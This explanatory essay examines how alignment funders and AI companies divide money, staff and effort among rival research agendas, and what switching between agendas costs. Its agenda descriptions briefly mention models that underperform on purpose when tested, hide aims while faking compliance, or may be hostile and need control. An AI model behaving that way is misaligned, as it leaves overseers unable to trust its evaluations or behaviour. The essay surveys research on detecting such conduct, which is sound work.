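# Dividing effort among rival AI alignment research agendas when dropping one is costly

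## What is being divided among alignment research agendas, and who decides?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what people want. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* adds that the systems should not cause harm as a side effect and that people should remain able to oversee and control them. Much of this research concerns systems that do not exist yet. Methods that work on today's models may fail as models grow more capable and act more independently, and nobody can say with confidence which will keep working.

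Because of that doubt, the field has split into many research agendas, each with its own account of what would make AI safe, its own methods and its own trained people. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third edition of an annual survey, covers about 70 of them. The review acknowledges that the unit is loose, since an agenda may be held together by a method, an aim, or just a group of people around the same leaders. Anthropic's project of tracing circuits inside neural networks is a tightly run agenda. The everyday work of training models to behave, which goes on at most AI companies, has no leader, and many of the people doing it would probably not call it an agenda.

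A team that spends this year on one agenda cannot spend it on another, so somebody has to choose. The choice matters more because dropping an agenda makes it harder to take up again later. A research team takes years to build and can scatter in a few months.

### Five of the agendas

The largest agenda by headcount works through training. Developers score a model's outputs and adjust the model to produce more of the kind that scored well. The approach relies on the hope that progress will stay fairly smooth and that a model that behaves well in training isn't hiding other aims.

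Interpretability researchers study the numbers that pass between a model's artificial neurons and try to work out what the model is computing. If they succeed, they could catch a deceptive model even when its behaviour is faultless.

*Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt (2025)* (2025) defines scalable oversight as supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot practically check. Debate is one of the best-known scalable oversight methods. AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge, on the theory that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one.

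Evaluations measure what a model can do and how it tends to behave, including whether it underperforms on purpose when it detects a test. Developers and regulators can use the results to decide when they need stronger precautions, but evaluations do not themselves make a model safer.

Theorists try to define mathematically what an agent or a goal is, and what it would mean for a training procedure to be safe. In one branch of this work, they look for proofs that a given procedure would produce a safe system if it had enough data and training time.

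These agendas differ both in method and in the scenario they are meant for. For many entries, Arb Research also recorded a "target case", meaning how hard alignment would have to turn out to be for the agenda to help. It listed capability evaluations as aimed at the average case, and the full reverse-engineering of neural networks as aimed at the worst case, in which AI systems seek power and hide it well. Moving a team from the first to the second therefore also changes which future the team prepares for, and comparing the quality of the two research programmes will not settle whether that change is wise.

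### What is scarce, and who holds it

Money used to be the obvious shortage, but in 2026 it is becoming less pressing. Resolution, a new nonprofit that combines theoretical and experimental alignment research, says one bottleneck to spending the funds now available is a lack of experienced researchers who could found teams. It concedes that its own recruiting may make this worse. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), a fundraising post from a platform that gives budgets to part-time grantmakers, similarly complains that everyone expects money from Anthropic and OpenAI to reach the field soon, but there are not enough good places to put it.

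The third scarce resource is computing power, which researchers need to run experiments on models and, increasingly, to run AI agents that do part of the research. The fourth is access to frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Resolution predicts that developers will keep some of these from wide release for long periods, and says a developer may refuse to share them with an outside group that has not invested heavily in security.

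AI companies hold all four. They pay the salaries, own or rent the computers, employ many of the senior people and have the unreleased models in house. But their managers do not fully control what researchers work on. Arb Research quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as saying, "I very rarely get to have anybody work on anything." He added that researchers work on what they want to. If that is right, individual researchers decide much of the allocation inside a company.

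Philanthropic funders control money, so they can pay researchers and buy computing time, but they cannot buy access to a model that its developer has not released. Government programmes are in much the same position, though they can also bring companies and other states into a joint fund. When Britain set up its Alignment Project, a grant programme for alignment research, it relied on companies for the dedicated computing power, which Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported would come from Amazon Web Services and Anthropic.

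Training programmes have less to spend, but more influence than their budgets suggest. By choosing mentors and matching newcomers to them, a programme such as MATS (originally ML Alignment Theory Scholars) helps determine which agendas will have trained people a few years later. MATS also offers fellows places as junior grantmakers at the field's largest funder, where they help investigate grants and shape future calls for proposals (*Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*).

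### Where the money goes

That funder is Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its giving to all causes, including global health, was just over $1 billion in 2025, according to Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

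Not all of this is alignment research, since fieldbuilding covers recruitment and training, and security is a separate subject. According to MATS, Coefficient's technical AI safety team, the part of the organization closest to the agendas described above, made somewhat more than $150 million in grants in 2025. Coefficient publishes individual grants but no total for each agenda. The best indication of how widely it spreads its funding is a 2025 call for proposals, listed by Arb Research, that offered $40 million across 21 research areas.

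The table compares Coefficient with some of the other funders. Coefficient's figures come from Coefficient itself. The rest come from *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), whose compiler warns that many of the numbers are best guesses.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M | over $1,000M |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors | $60M | $350M |
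| Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by Jaan Tallinn | $35M | $30M |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M |
| Manifund | $6M | $6M |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250M |

The expected figures are especially rough. Longview's is double the amount by which a running total on its website grew in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation's covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of models. Some money is also counted twice, when one funder passes it on through another. Even so, Coefficient clearly gave the most, supplying roughly 70% of the giving that the bulletin lists for 2025, and it would supply a little over half in 2026 if the estimates hold. For several years, a small group of grantmakers at one organisation has had more say over the outside agendas than the rest of philanthropy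 combined.

Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, is a much smaller funder in this field. It gave $10 million to 27 projects in 2025, mostly at universities. The foundation has not published its total for 2026, but an outside estimate is $20 million. No breakdown by agenda exists for either year.

One recent grant shows how concentrated the decisions can be. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on how hiring goes and how much computing the organisation needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Manifund calls it the largest AI safety grant Coefficient has made. Coefficient is for now the only funder, so a single decision set the budget for a group that is meant to grow to 40 to 80 people. But Resolution plans to spread the money over several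 areas, including scalable oversight, the theory of how neural networks learn, and game theory, with a research director in charge of each division. Coefficient has in effect let its grantee decide part of how to diversify.

The British government instead divides its money among many projects. The Alignment Project opened in July 2025 with a little over £15 million. On 20 February 2026 the government announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) that the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and named the first 60 projects to receive grants. Grants are worth up to £1 million each. UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101, and funded about one in thirteen of the total. At the exchange rate of the time, the whole fund was worth less than a quarter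 of the Resolution grant.

UK AISI judged the applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the quality of the team. These criteria apply to individual proposals, not to the balance among agendas. The institute said it wanted a multidisciplinary effort, and the winners include economists, mathematicians and cognitive scientists, but the mix depended heavily on who applied. The support also comes in rounds, with gaps between them. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* listed applications as closed and expected to reopen in summer 2026. Several members of the alignment team that ran the fund have left to found Resolution, as has the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving.

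Manifund operates on a much smaller scale. In 2025 it let 13 individuals give away a total of $2 million, each using their own judgement. Its favourite success is a set of grants worth $143,000 in August 2023, which got Timaeus started, a small group taking an unusual mathematical approach to how networks learn. Timaeus later merged into Resolution. Manifund is raising money, so it naturally leads with its best result, and it says openly that it is counting successes. Still, the case shows that a sum too small to show up in any of the totals above can decide whether an agenda exists.

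### Where the people work

Staffing is a better guide to the division of effort than money, because companies do not publish what they spend on each agenda. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives a total of about 600 full-time technical staff in AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022, and another 500 in non-technical work such as policy. Arb Research goes further and offers an estimate for most agendas. A selection:

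| Agenda | What its researchers do | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Adjust models by training on their outputs | over 500 |
| Reverse engineering | Recover the algorithms inside a network | 100–200 |
| Capability evaluations | Measure what models are able to do | 100 or more |
| Pragmatic interpretability | Use partial views of a model's internals on specific safety problems | 30–60 |
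| Scheming evaluations | Test whether models pursue hidden aims while faking compliance | 30–60 |
| Control | Get useful work safely out of models that may be hostile | 5–50 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | Supervise strong models with weaker ones | 2–20 |
| Heuristic explanations | Predict a network's rare behaviours from a mathematical account of its workings | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Build a mathematical theory of agents and of alignment between them | 3 |
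| Debate; agent foundations | Have AI systems argue before a judge; clarify concepts such as agency | no figure |

These numbers are rough, as Arb Research acknowledges. Its staff spent about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of the agendas. Some ranges are too wide to be very informative, such as the one for control, which runs from five people to fifty. The same person can also appear under several agendas. Two interpretability entries have the same list of names and the same estimate, which suggests that nobody counted them separately. After publication, a commenter pointed out that the entry on the company AE Studio listed three outputs under titles that did not exist, and Arb Research corrected them.

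The two sources' counts also cannot cover the same population. If more than 500 people work on iterative alignment alone, a total of 600 for the whole technical field leaves fewer than 100 for everything else. Most likely, Arb Research included the teams that turn a raw model into a usable product, whose work makes the model both safer and more pleasant to use. Whether those people count as alignment researchers depends on the definition, and the choice greatly changes how the field appears to be divided.

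Even with these problems, the estimates show far more people working on interpretability than on theory. The fourteen interpretability entries add up to between 384 and 934 people, and the eight theoretical entries that have an estimate add up to between 14 and 73. Double counting inflates both sums, the first probably more than the second, but it would have to be extreme to close the gap. A funder who moved ten people out of interpretability would barely change it, but ten people is more than three times the entire staff of the learning-theoretic agenda.

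Less is public about alignment work inside the companies. Arb Research estimated that safety staff made up under 5% of employees at each of five large AI developers. It lists thirteen teams at Anthropic, including separate groups for interpretability, control, alignment evaluations and the oversight of stronger systems. Google DeepMind has seven, including one for interpretability and one for automating alignment research, and has published a general account of its approach. OpenAI has an alignment team and a larger safety organisation that includes an interpretability group. It has no public alignment agenda and has not named a successor to Superalignment, its earlier flagship effort.

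None of the three labs publishes a headcount or a computing budget for each team. For Google DeepMind, Arb Research gives only one spending figure, £1.3 billion for the entire lab in 2024, which excludes most of the cost, such as the computing behind its Gemini models. Outsiders also cannot tell much about a team's direction from its name. Anthropic's interpretability group, for example, kept its name while its agenda shifted. Anthropic writes that the group began by mapping the internal mechanisms of models and now increasingly applies its methods to real models.

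Resolution's founders think the companies' research is less varied than it looks. In their view, most safety research there "has collapsed into too few total bets", nearly all of them experimental, because urgent work on the next model pulls everyone in the same direction. They had an interest in saying so, since they were recruiting people who might otherwise join a company. But they could be right even though Anthropic has thirteen teams, because many teams can depend on the same assumption, for example that what researchers observe in testing will carry over to real use. If that assumption is wrong, the work of all those teams will suffer.

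### Two stated policies

MATS is one of the few organisations that have explained how they choose among agendas. Its staff describe what they support as a "diverse portfolio" of agendas that might prove useful in different worlds, and they accept the comparison with hedging a bet. At the time they wrote this, the portfolio included interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, research on AI systems that do not act as agents, and some technical work on governance. They also argue that progress on one agenda may help with others. Advances in interpretability, for instance, could make it easier for AI systems to help audit other AI systems.

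AE Studio, a software consultancy that funds alignment research from its own profits, instead looks for approaches that others have passed over. It argues that researchers have properly explored only a small part of a vast space of possible approaches, and that the dominant agendas may have settled on local maxima, where every small change makes things worse even though something much better lies further off. If so, the field would learn more from taking "many shots on goal" in unexplored areas than from adding another team to a popular agenda. The company published ten ideas, several of them drawing on neuroscience, and invited outsiders to send in more. Arb Research estimates that 15 people work on the programme.

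The two rules can lead to opposite choices. A portfolio in MATS's sense can include a popular agenda if it would succeed in a world where the others fail. Under AE Studio's rule, an agenda becomes a lower priority as more people work on it, even if it is still the most promising one. Neglect can also be a poor guide, because researchers may have ignored an idea for good reasons. AE Studio accepts that many of its ten guesses may prove ill-conceived, which is partly why it asks experts for criticism.

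Both are rules for taking agendas on. Neither gives a test for when to let one go, or puts a price on doing so.

### Sunk costs and switching costs

Suppose a funder has paid $3 million over two years for a team of five to work on interpretability. New results make scalable oversight look more promising, and the funder wonders whether to move the team. The $3 million is a sunk cost that nobody can recover, so it should not affect the decision. It is a common mistake to continue because "we have put too much into this to stop now."

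If the funder moved the five researchers to scalable oversight, they would need perhaps six months to learn the new methods and literature before they produced anything useful. At $1.5 million a year for the team, that is a switching cost of $750,000. The funder can still avoid this cost by leaving the team where it is, so it belongs in the calculation. The move makes sense only if the expected results from scalable oversight are worth over $750,000 more than those from the team's current agenda.

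The two are easy to confuse because they often result from the same past spending. The $3 million is gone, but some of it produced skills, software and a group of people who know how to work together. If the team breaks up and interpretability later comes back into favour, the funder will have to pay for all of that again, and this restart cost may well be higher than the cost of leaving. The money already spent is no reason to continue, but the two years it would take to rebuild the team may be a very good one, depending on how likely it is that anyone will want the team back.

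If switching were free, funders could simply assign each team to the agenda that looked best that year and move it when the evidence changed. When leaving an agenda and returning to it both use up resources, funders also have to consider evidence that may arrive later. It might be worth keeping a weaker agenda going in case it later looks better, or staying with the favourite for some time after another agenda overtakes it. It might equally be a waste, if keeping an agenda going takes more resources than its likely results would justify. When should funders and AI companies spread their effort over several agendas, and when should they concentrate it on the one that currently looks most likely to succeed? How far do an agenda's prospects have to fall before dropping it is worth the resources lost by switching?

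## What does it cost to leave an agenda and come back to it?

The $750,000 in the example above covers only the months in which five people learn a new subject. Closing an agenda has other costs, several of which arise only if the funder later wants to resume it.

The most obvious loss is specialised skill, since someone who has spent three years on the internals of neural networks works faster on that subject than on any other. A team also has tools, code and unwritten knowledge, such as which striking results came from a bug or which experiments it tried and quietly abandoned. It attracts students, who tend to pick subjects that have mentors and jobs. A researcher who moves loses standing among the people who know the earlier work, and a funder that closes an agenda at short notice may find that the next group it approaches wants a longer guarantee.

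| Part of the cost | On leaving | On returning | As time passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised skill | Slow first months in the new subject | Refresher for old members, full training for replacements | Rises quickly, then levels off |
| Unwritten know-how | Almost nothing | Old mistakes made again | Low while somebody remembers, then high |
| Tools and code | Almost nothing | Repair or rewriting | Rises with each new generation of models |
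| New students | Trainees lose their mentors | Years of recruiting and teaching | Rises until the last trained group has gone |
| Reputation | Lost standing, lost trust | Higher pay or longer guarantees | May fade |

To see how much time away can matter, take the same team of five at $300,000 per person per year. Suppose that a former member needs six months to get back up to speed and a newcomer needs two years. Suppose also that each year 30% of the former members who could still return become unavailable for good. After t years, the expected cost of rebuilding the team is

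5 × [$150,000 + $450,000 × (1 − 0.7^t)].

That comes to $1.4 million after one year, $2.2 million after three and $2.6 million after five. It cannot exceed $3 million, the price of training five newcomers, so most of the loss of skill happens early. Know-how is lost later if one veteran is enough to pass it on. The chance that at least one of the five could still return is 88% after three years, 60% after five and 13% after ten. The 30% is only an assumption, and colleagues often leave together, which would cause know-how to be lost sooner.

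### How much money it takes to move a scientist

The closest measurements come from other sciences. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Harvard Business School economist Kyle Myers (2020) used records from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to estimate what it takes to draw biomedical researchers towards a new topic. The NIH lets scientists propose their own projects for much of its funding, but it also issues calls for applications on narrow subjects, such as paediatric brain tumours. It sets money aside for each call, usually $2–3 million (Myers 2019, *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*).

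To measure how far a scientist would have to move, Myers compared the text of each call with the scientist's earlier publications. The comparison used an algorithm that the US National Library of Medicine runs to find related articles. It scores the similarity of documents a and b as

Sim(a, b) = Σ w(j, a) × w(j, b),

summed over all topics j. The weight w(j, a) is large when document a mentions topic j often and few other documents mention it at all. Two papers that both mention cells therefore score very little, while two that keep returning to the same rare virus score highly.

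Nobody can directly observe the cost of moving, so Myers inferred it from who applied. Every scientist in the data chose whether to apply to each call, which makes 20.2 million pairs of scientist and call, and the scientist applied in only about one pair in 1,800. If scientists are as likely to apply to a distant call with more money as to a nearby call with less, the extra money must be just enough to make up for the extra distance. The exchange rate between money and distance is the effect of money on the chance of applying, divided by the effect of similarity.

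A larger sum attracts more applicants, but the expected competition deters some scientists from applying, so a simple comparison understates how attractive the money is. Myers estimated how many competitors each scientist should have expected, based on how closely the call matched other scientists' work, and controlled for that number. This raised the estimated effect of money by roughly 70 to 90%, depending on the version of the model.

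Even so, money was a weak incentive to change direction. Scientists valued staying one standard deviation closer to their earlier work about as much as a fourfold increase in expected funding. The abstract of an early draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the sum at an extra $1 million a year. One standard deviation is a fairly small change. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A trial of a dengue vaccine in monkeys and a new method for tracking genetic changes in viruses would both lie within one standard deviation of that person's average next project. Myers calculates that scientists would want roughly $4 million in expected funding to change their work by 30%, far more than the NIH awards under any of its common grants.

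Researchers are also much less willing to apply when a topic is further from their own work. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. A funder that tried to reopen an agenda with a call for proposals would therefore attract mostly people already working on closely related topics. If those people had all left, it might attract no suitable applicants.

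But the $4 million is not a switching cost in the sense used here, because most of a grant pays for research that the funder wanted anyway and only part of it compensates for the move. Myers also found that the extra cost of targeted research may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue it. The figure also combines several reasons scientists are reluctant to move. Moving can require new knowledge and new laboratory equipment, a single piece of which routinely costs more than $100,000, and some scientists simply prefer their old subject. NIH staff told Myers that they often write calls to fill gaps in their portfolio, so some scientists may have stayed away because the topic was unattractive, even if it was close to their own.

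Myers then studied how winning affected the scientists, comparing those whose proposals were equally good but whose chances differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. Winners published more, and their papers came closer to the subject of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years. That is discouraging for a funder who wants to move a team to a new subject permanently. But if the scientists were returning to their old subjects, it is mildly good news for anyone who may want those subjects revived.

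Because switching agendas is hard, the headcounts in the previous section are weak evidence of which agendas researchers now think are most promising. Some of the hundreds of people in interpretability may be there because they started there, and would choose something else if they were starting today.

### What happens to the work of people who move

Myers estimated how willing researchers are to change direction. *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2022) examined the work researchers produced after they had done so, using 37 million papers and 1.8 million patents. The effect sizes below come from this draft. *Nature* published the final version in 2025 as "The pivot penalty in research". It covers 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents and reaches the same conclusion, according to Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty”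 that affects researchers exploring new fields*.

Their measure of distance uses the journals that a paper cites. For each author they count how often each journal appears in the references of the previous three years' work, and do the same for the new paper. If R is the list of counts for the old work and r the list for the new paper, the size of the pivot is

Φ = 1 − (r · R) / (‖r‖ ‖R‖).

The fraction is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists. An author who cites the same journals in the same proportions scores 0, and one who cites only new journals scores 1. Someone who used to cite journals X and Y equally, and now cites Y and Z equally, scores 0.5. For patents, Hill and colleagues used technology codes in place of journals.

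A paper counted as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Papers with the smallest pivots were hits 7.4% of the time, and those with the largest 2.2%. For patents, the rates were 8.0% and 3.8%. The pattern held in 93% of 154 scientific fields and grew stronger over five decades. Large pivots were at an even greater disadvantage in producing papers in the top 0.1%, so rare big successes did not make up for the many failures.

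The COVID-19 pandemic let Hill and colleagues test the effect of changing topics when the reason came from outside science. By May 2020, 4.5% of all new papers concerned the disease, and their median pivot was 0.82, against 0.60 for other papers that year. Because the papers were too new to have many citations, the team judged them mainly by the past record of the journals that accepted them. COVID papers appeared in better journals on average, as one would expect given the interest in the subject, but those whose authors had moved furthest from their earlier work did worst. The 45% of COVID papers with the largest pivots appeared in less prominent journals than non-COVID papers whose authors had stayed fairly close to their earlier work. The penalty remained when the team compared papers by the same person.

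An important new subject can reward people who enter it, but the reward may go mainly to those who were already working on related subjects. This matters to a funder who wants to move money to whichever agenda is currently favoured.

### Is the penalty real?

Citations are a poor measure of what an alignment funder wants. A paper that opens a neglected agenda may get few citations simply because almost nobody works on that agenda yet. Hill and colleagues partly address this by also measuring practical use. Later patents were 43% less likely to cite the papers with the largest pivots than those with the smallest. Patents with the largest pivots had a 29% lower market value, which the team estimated from movements in the company's share price. These measures don't depend on academics' opinions, although they favour work that companies can use soon.

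Reputation might explain part of the result, since readers may overlook an unfamiliar name. When the team compared papers that one person had published in the same journal in the same year, the penalty was about 28% less steep. Most of the penalty remained, most likely because researchers had less expertise in the areas they moved to. Those who moved far tended to combine earlier ideas in unusual ways, but their papers lacked the established combinations that most high-impact work builds on.

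It is harder to rule out that the movers were different to begin with. People whose research is going well have less reason to leave it, so some of those who left were probably heading for weaker papers anyway. Comparing papers by the same person removes lasting differences in talent, but not the effect of a temporary slump that prompts a change of subject. The measure also treats a hurried side project the same as the first result of a year's retraining. Because it goes back only three years, it captures the jump but not how well people do once they have settled in. It would also count a return to an old subject after four years away as a jump, so the headline figures cannot show whether coming back is easier than arriving for the first time.

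Kao and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, present further objections from a reviewer for The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research. They organised only this one evaluation, which was of the working paper. The reviewer praised the data and the breadth of the findings but thought the benefits of pivoting needed more exploration. The rewards might arrive later than the study allows for, or journals' preferences might have changed. The reviewer also questioned measuring distance by journal rather than by field.

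*Nature* argued in an editorial published with the study that science should encourage and celebrate the willingness to explore new fields. If part of the penalty comes from how journals and employers treat newcomers, a funder can offset that part by judging the work itself and paying for a longer trial, but it still has to pay for the expertise newcomers lack.

### Know-how that nobody wrote down

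The best-known argument about the cost of returning to work after the original people have gone comes from a very different field, nuclear weapons design. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, drew on the history of nuclear weapons programs and the recollections of designers. They concluded that the work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, "embodied in people rather than words, equations, or diagrams". If design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, they argued, the weapons would in a qualified sense have been uninvented. They argued that a country that started again would have to do something closer to reinventing the weapons than copying them.

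According to an account of the argument in The Independent, newcomers working without teachers fail at first and learn slowly, if at all. Some procedures are so particular that even experienced laboratory scientists need face-to-face instruction or long trial and error. On this view, an archive is a poor substitute for learning directly from the previous generation, and restarting the work becomes much harder once the last people who could teach it retire or die.

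The prediction of what would happen after a long halt rests on indirect evidence from how weapons programs developed and spread and from what designers remembered. Designers also have some interest in believing that nobody could do their work from the files alone. Weapons design is an extreme case too, because secrecy lets much less knowledge circulate outside the laboratory than in an ordinary science.

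Alignment researchers publish many of their papers and much of their code, so an outsider could recover more of an abandoned agenda than of an abandoned weapons program. That helps less with an agenda pursued inside a company, which may never publish its failed experiments or its results on unreleased models. Researchers reviving an alignment agenda would also usually be returning to something that had never succeeded, unlike people rebuilding a weapon that had once worked. The researchers might therefore struggle to tell whether they had lost a skill or the idea was wrong.

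### Would the costs be as high in alignment?

Moving between two experimental agendas probably carries a smaller penalty than the biomedical figures suggest. Alignment researchers need few specialised instruments, and interpretability and scalable oversight can use the same computers and much of the same software for training and running models. Many skills also carry over, such as programming and designing experiments on language models. Hill and colleagues connect the growing penalty with increasingly narrow specialisation, and a young field has had less time to specialise. However, they found the penalty at every career stage, so a team cannot avoid it just by hiring early-career researchers.

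Rapid change lowers the cost of leaving in another way. If a new generation of models makes last year's methods obsolete, the people who stay must retrain too, so the funder should count only the extra retraining that a move requires. AI systems that tutor newcomers or explain an unfamiliar codebase may shorten that extra retraining.

The reviewer's objection to using journals matters a good deal here, because researchers in interpretability and scalable oversight cite many of the same machine-learning conferences. The measure used by Hill and colleagues would therefore show only a short move between them. The move may really be short, or the measure may be too coarse to distinguish reading a model's internal numbers from designing a debate. A move from either agenda to the mathematical theory of agents is much more clearly a long one, since the tools hardly overlap, and the six months in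 the running example would be optimistic.

The cost that comes from researchers' preferences probably applies in full to alignment. Many alignment researchers chose their agenda because they believe it addresses the real danger, and they may resign if a manager reassigns them. Leaving is easy because other employers are short of experienced people. A resignation takes a researcher from the old agenda without adding one to the new agenda.

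An agenda's size affects how hard it is to resume more than how hard it is to leave. Reverse engineering is spread over several employers, so if one funder left, plenty of others would still maintain the code and teach students. If the three people on the learning-theoretic agenda lost their funding and all found other work, a later funder would have their papers but nobody to ask about them.

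## When does spreading effort beat backing the favourite?

In the simplest version of the problem, a funder commits its whole budget today and cannot revise the plan as it learns more. Real funders can, which complicates the answer, but most of the disagreement about diversification already arises in the simple case.

### Why a funder is not an investor

One argument for diversifying comes from finance. Losing half your savings usually hurts more than gaining the same amount helps, so most investors accept a slightly lower average return in exchange for a smaller chance of a large loss. Some people in AI safety similarly argue that if a field puts everything into the research agenda with the highest expected value (the best average result across all possible outcomes), it will have nothing left if that agenda fails.

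Critics answer that the comparison is mistaken. For someone trying to prevent a catastrophe, cutting its probability from 10% to 9% is worth as much as cutting it from 5% to 4%. A funder with that aim should therefore be indifferent to risk and choose whichever plan lowers the probability most, even if another plan's results would be more predictable.

In *Against philanthropic diversification*, JKM (2022) argues that people who split their gifts to avoid backing a failure give up some of the good they expect to do for their own reassurance. JKM compares this to a mistake in an example from the philosopher Hilary Greaves and colleagues. In one version, a coin toss decides how well the world goes. If a donor does nothing, the world scores 10 on heads and 0 on tails. A gift to charity A adds 10 either way, while a gift to charity B adds 1 on heads and 21 on tails. A donor who wants to be sure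 of having made a difference might prefer A. But A leaves the world with an even chance of 10 or 20, and B with an even chance of 11 or 21, so B is better for everyone except perhaps the donor.

JKM makes an exception for donors large enough to fill a charity's budget or, for billionaires, to run into diminishing returns across a whole cause. Coefficient Giving is clearly that large. What a small funder should do alongside it is a separate question.

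A large funder can have good reasons to diversify even if it doesn't mind risk. Extra work on one agenda may achieve less and less. A second success may be worth much less than the first, and different agendas may fail for unrelated reasons. Working on an agenda also shows how promising it is, which is useful to a funder who can still change course.

### A worked example

Suppose agenda A has a 60% chance of being sound and agenda B has a 50% chance. A sound agenda has a 20% chance of producing a breakthrough in each team-year, and an unsound one never produces one. Nobody can tell beforehand which agendas are sound. For now, assume that one breakthrough on either agenda is enough.

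If an agenda has a probability p of being sound and receives n team-years, its chance of at least one breakthrough is

p × (1 − 0.8^n),

because 0.8^n is the chance that a sound agenda fails n times in a row. Ten team-years on A therefore succeed 53.6% of the time. Five on each agenda give A a 40.3% chance and B a 33.6% chance. If the agendas are independent, both fail 39.6% of the time, so the even split succeeds 60.4% of the time.

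That advantage depends on the assumptions, as the table shows.

| Situation | All on A | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| 10 team-years, independent agendas | 53.6% | 60.4% |
| 10 team-years, B can be sound only if A is | 53.6% | 51.4% |
| 10 team-years, teams half as productive on B | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| 2 team-years, independent agendas | 21.6% | 20.8% |
| 10 team-years, no results from an agenda with fewer than 6 | 53.6% | 0% |
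| 12 team-years, same minimum of 6 | 55.9% | 64.8% |
| 10 team-years, both agendas must succeed | 0% | 13.6% |

Splitting helps in the first case because A has a 40% chance of being unsound, so no amount of work on A alone can raise the chance of success above 60%. With unlimited work on two independent agendas, the maximum is 80%. The first team-year on A adds 12 percentage points to the chance of success, but the tenth adds only 1.6.

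The best plan puts six team-years on A and four on B. It succeeds 60.7% of the time, slightly more often than an even split. The exact division matters less than putting some effort into each agenda. If everything is on A, moving a single team-year to B raises the chance of success from 53.6% to 56.8%, almost half the total gain available. B can be much less promising than A and still deserve some effort. An even split beats putting everything on A as long as B has at least a 33% chance of being sound, and a 17% chance is enough to justify giving B the last of the ten team-years.

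A funder with only two team-years should spend both on the favourite, A, because diminishing returns matter little at that scale. After one team-year on A, a second on A adds 9.6 points, while one on B adds only 8.8, because work on B makes a difference only if A has not already succeeded. A third team-year adds slightly more on B (7.8 points) than on A (7.7), so a funder with more money should start to spread it.

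Teams may also be better at one agenda than the other. In the third row, each team-year on a sound B has only a 10% chance of a breakthrough, perhaps because the people came from A and have yet to learn the new subject. An even split is then slightly worse than staying with A, but moving two of the ten team-years still helps a little, raising the chance of success to 54.7%. The pivot penalty that Hill and colleagues measured is therefore a reason to move fewer people, and only a large penalty would justify moving nobody.

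### Agendas that fail together

B might depend on A. For example, a method for checking AI debates by reading the debaters' internal states could work only if researchers can read those states. If B can be sound only when A is, B offers no protection against A being unsound, and the figure for the even split falls to 51.4%.

A smaller overlap does less damage. When the agendas are independent, B is sound in half of the cases where A is sound, and the even split keeps some advantage until that share reaches about 75%. At the other extreme, an agenda C that is sound exactly when A is not has a 40% chance of being sound. C is less likely to be sound than B, but it complements A much better, and splitting effort between A and C succeeds 67.2% of the time.

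Krakovna (2017) similarly argues in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, a post for the Future of Life Institute, that a line of research is worthwhile if it helps cover the range of reasonable assumptions. The post focuses most on the assumption that future AI systems will resemble present ones. If they do, researchers can learn a lot from experiments on today's systems; if not, there is a stronger case for deriving safety properties from first principles or looking for other designs. Other assumptions concern whether developers should state safety requirements directly or have systems learn them from data, and whether future systems will consist of many separately trained parts, a possibility Krakovna considered neglected.

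On this view, even controversial work can be useful. Krakovna gives the example of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a theoretical research group whose combination of assumptions nobody else was exploring. Krakovna suggests that funders could filter proposals for quality and then use a lottery to choose among those that pass, which would stop them from always picking work that fits their own assumptions.

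This argument is better than the one from finance because it concerns which agendas would fail together. A funder can use it to look for an agenda like C, but not to decide how probable an assumption must be before a team should work on it. In the running example, even an agenda that could work only where A fails would need about an 8% chance of being sound to justify one of the ten team-years. Below that, another year on A would do more good.

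A broader case for uncorrelated bets appeared in 2026, as money became less scarce. Its premise is that the main danger is now overlooking good projects that don't fit existing ways of judging grants, rather than funding the wrong ones. On this view, funders should look for people with different worldviews and ideas of what counts as evidence, back many small experiments, and review them after six to twelve months. The suggestions include citizens' assemblies and mindfulness training for safety researchers.

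Supporters of this view would choose the approach that survives the widest range of plausible futures over the one that maximises expected value, even if its typical return is lower. But in the first row of the table, the split both covers more possibilities and has the higher chance of success, so the funder gives up nothing by choosing it. Where the two aims do conflict, the funder has to accept a lower chance of success to get wider coverage, and the argument gives little reason to do that. Being different from existing agendas also makes a project useful only if it has a reasonable chance of working. Even when money is plentiful, experienced people are scarce, and a project that is unlikely to work still takes up their time.

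### When half-finished work is worth nothing

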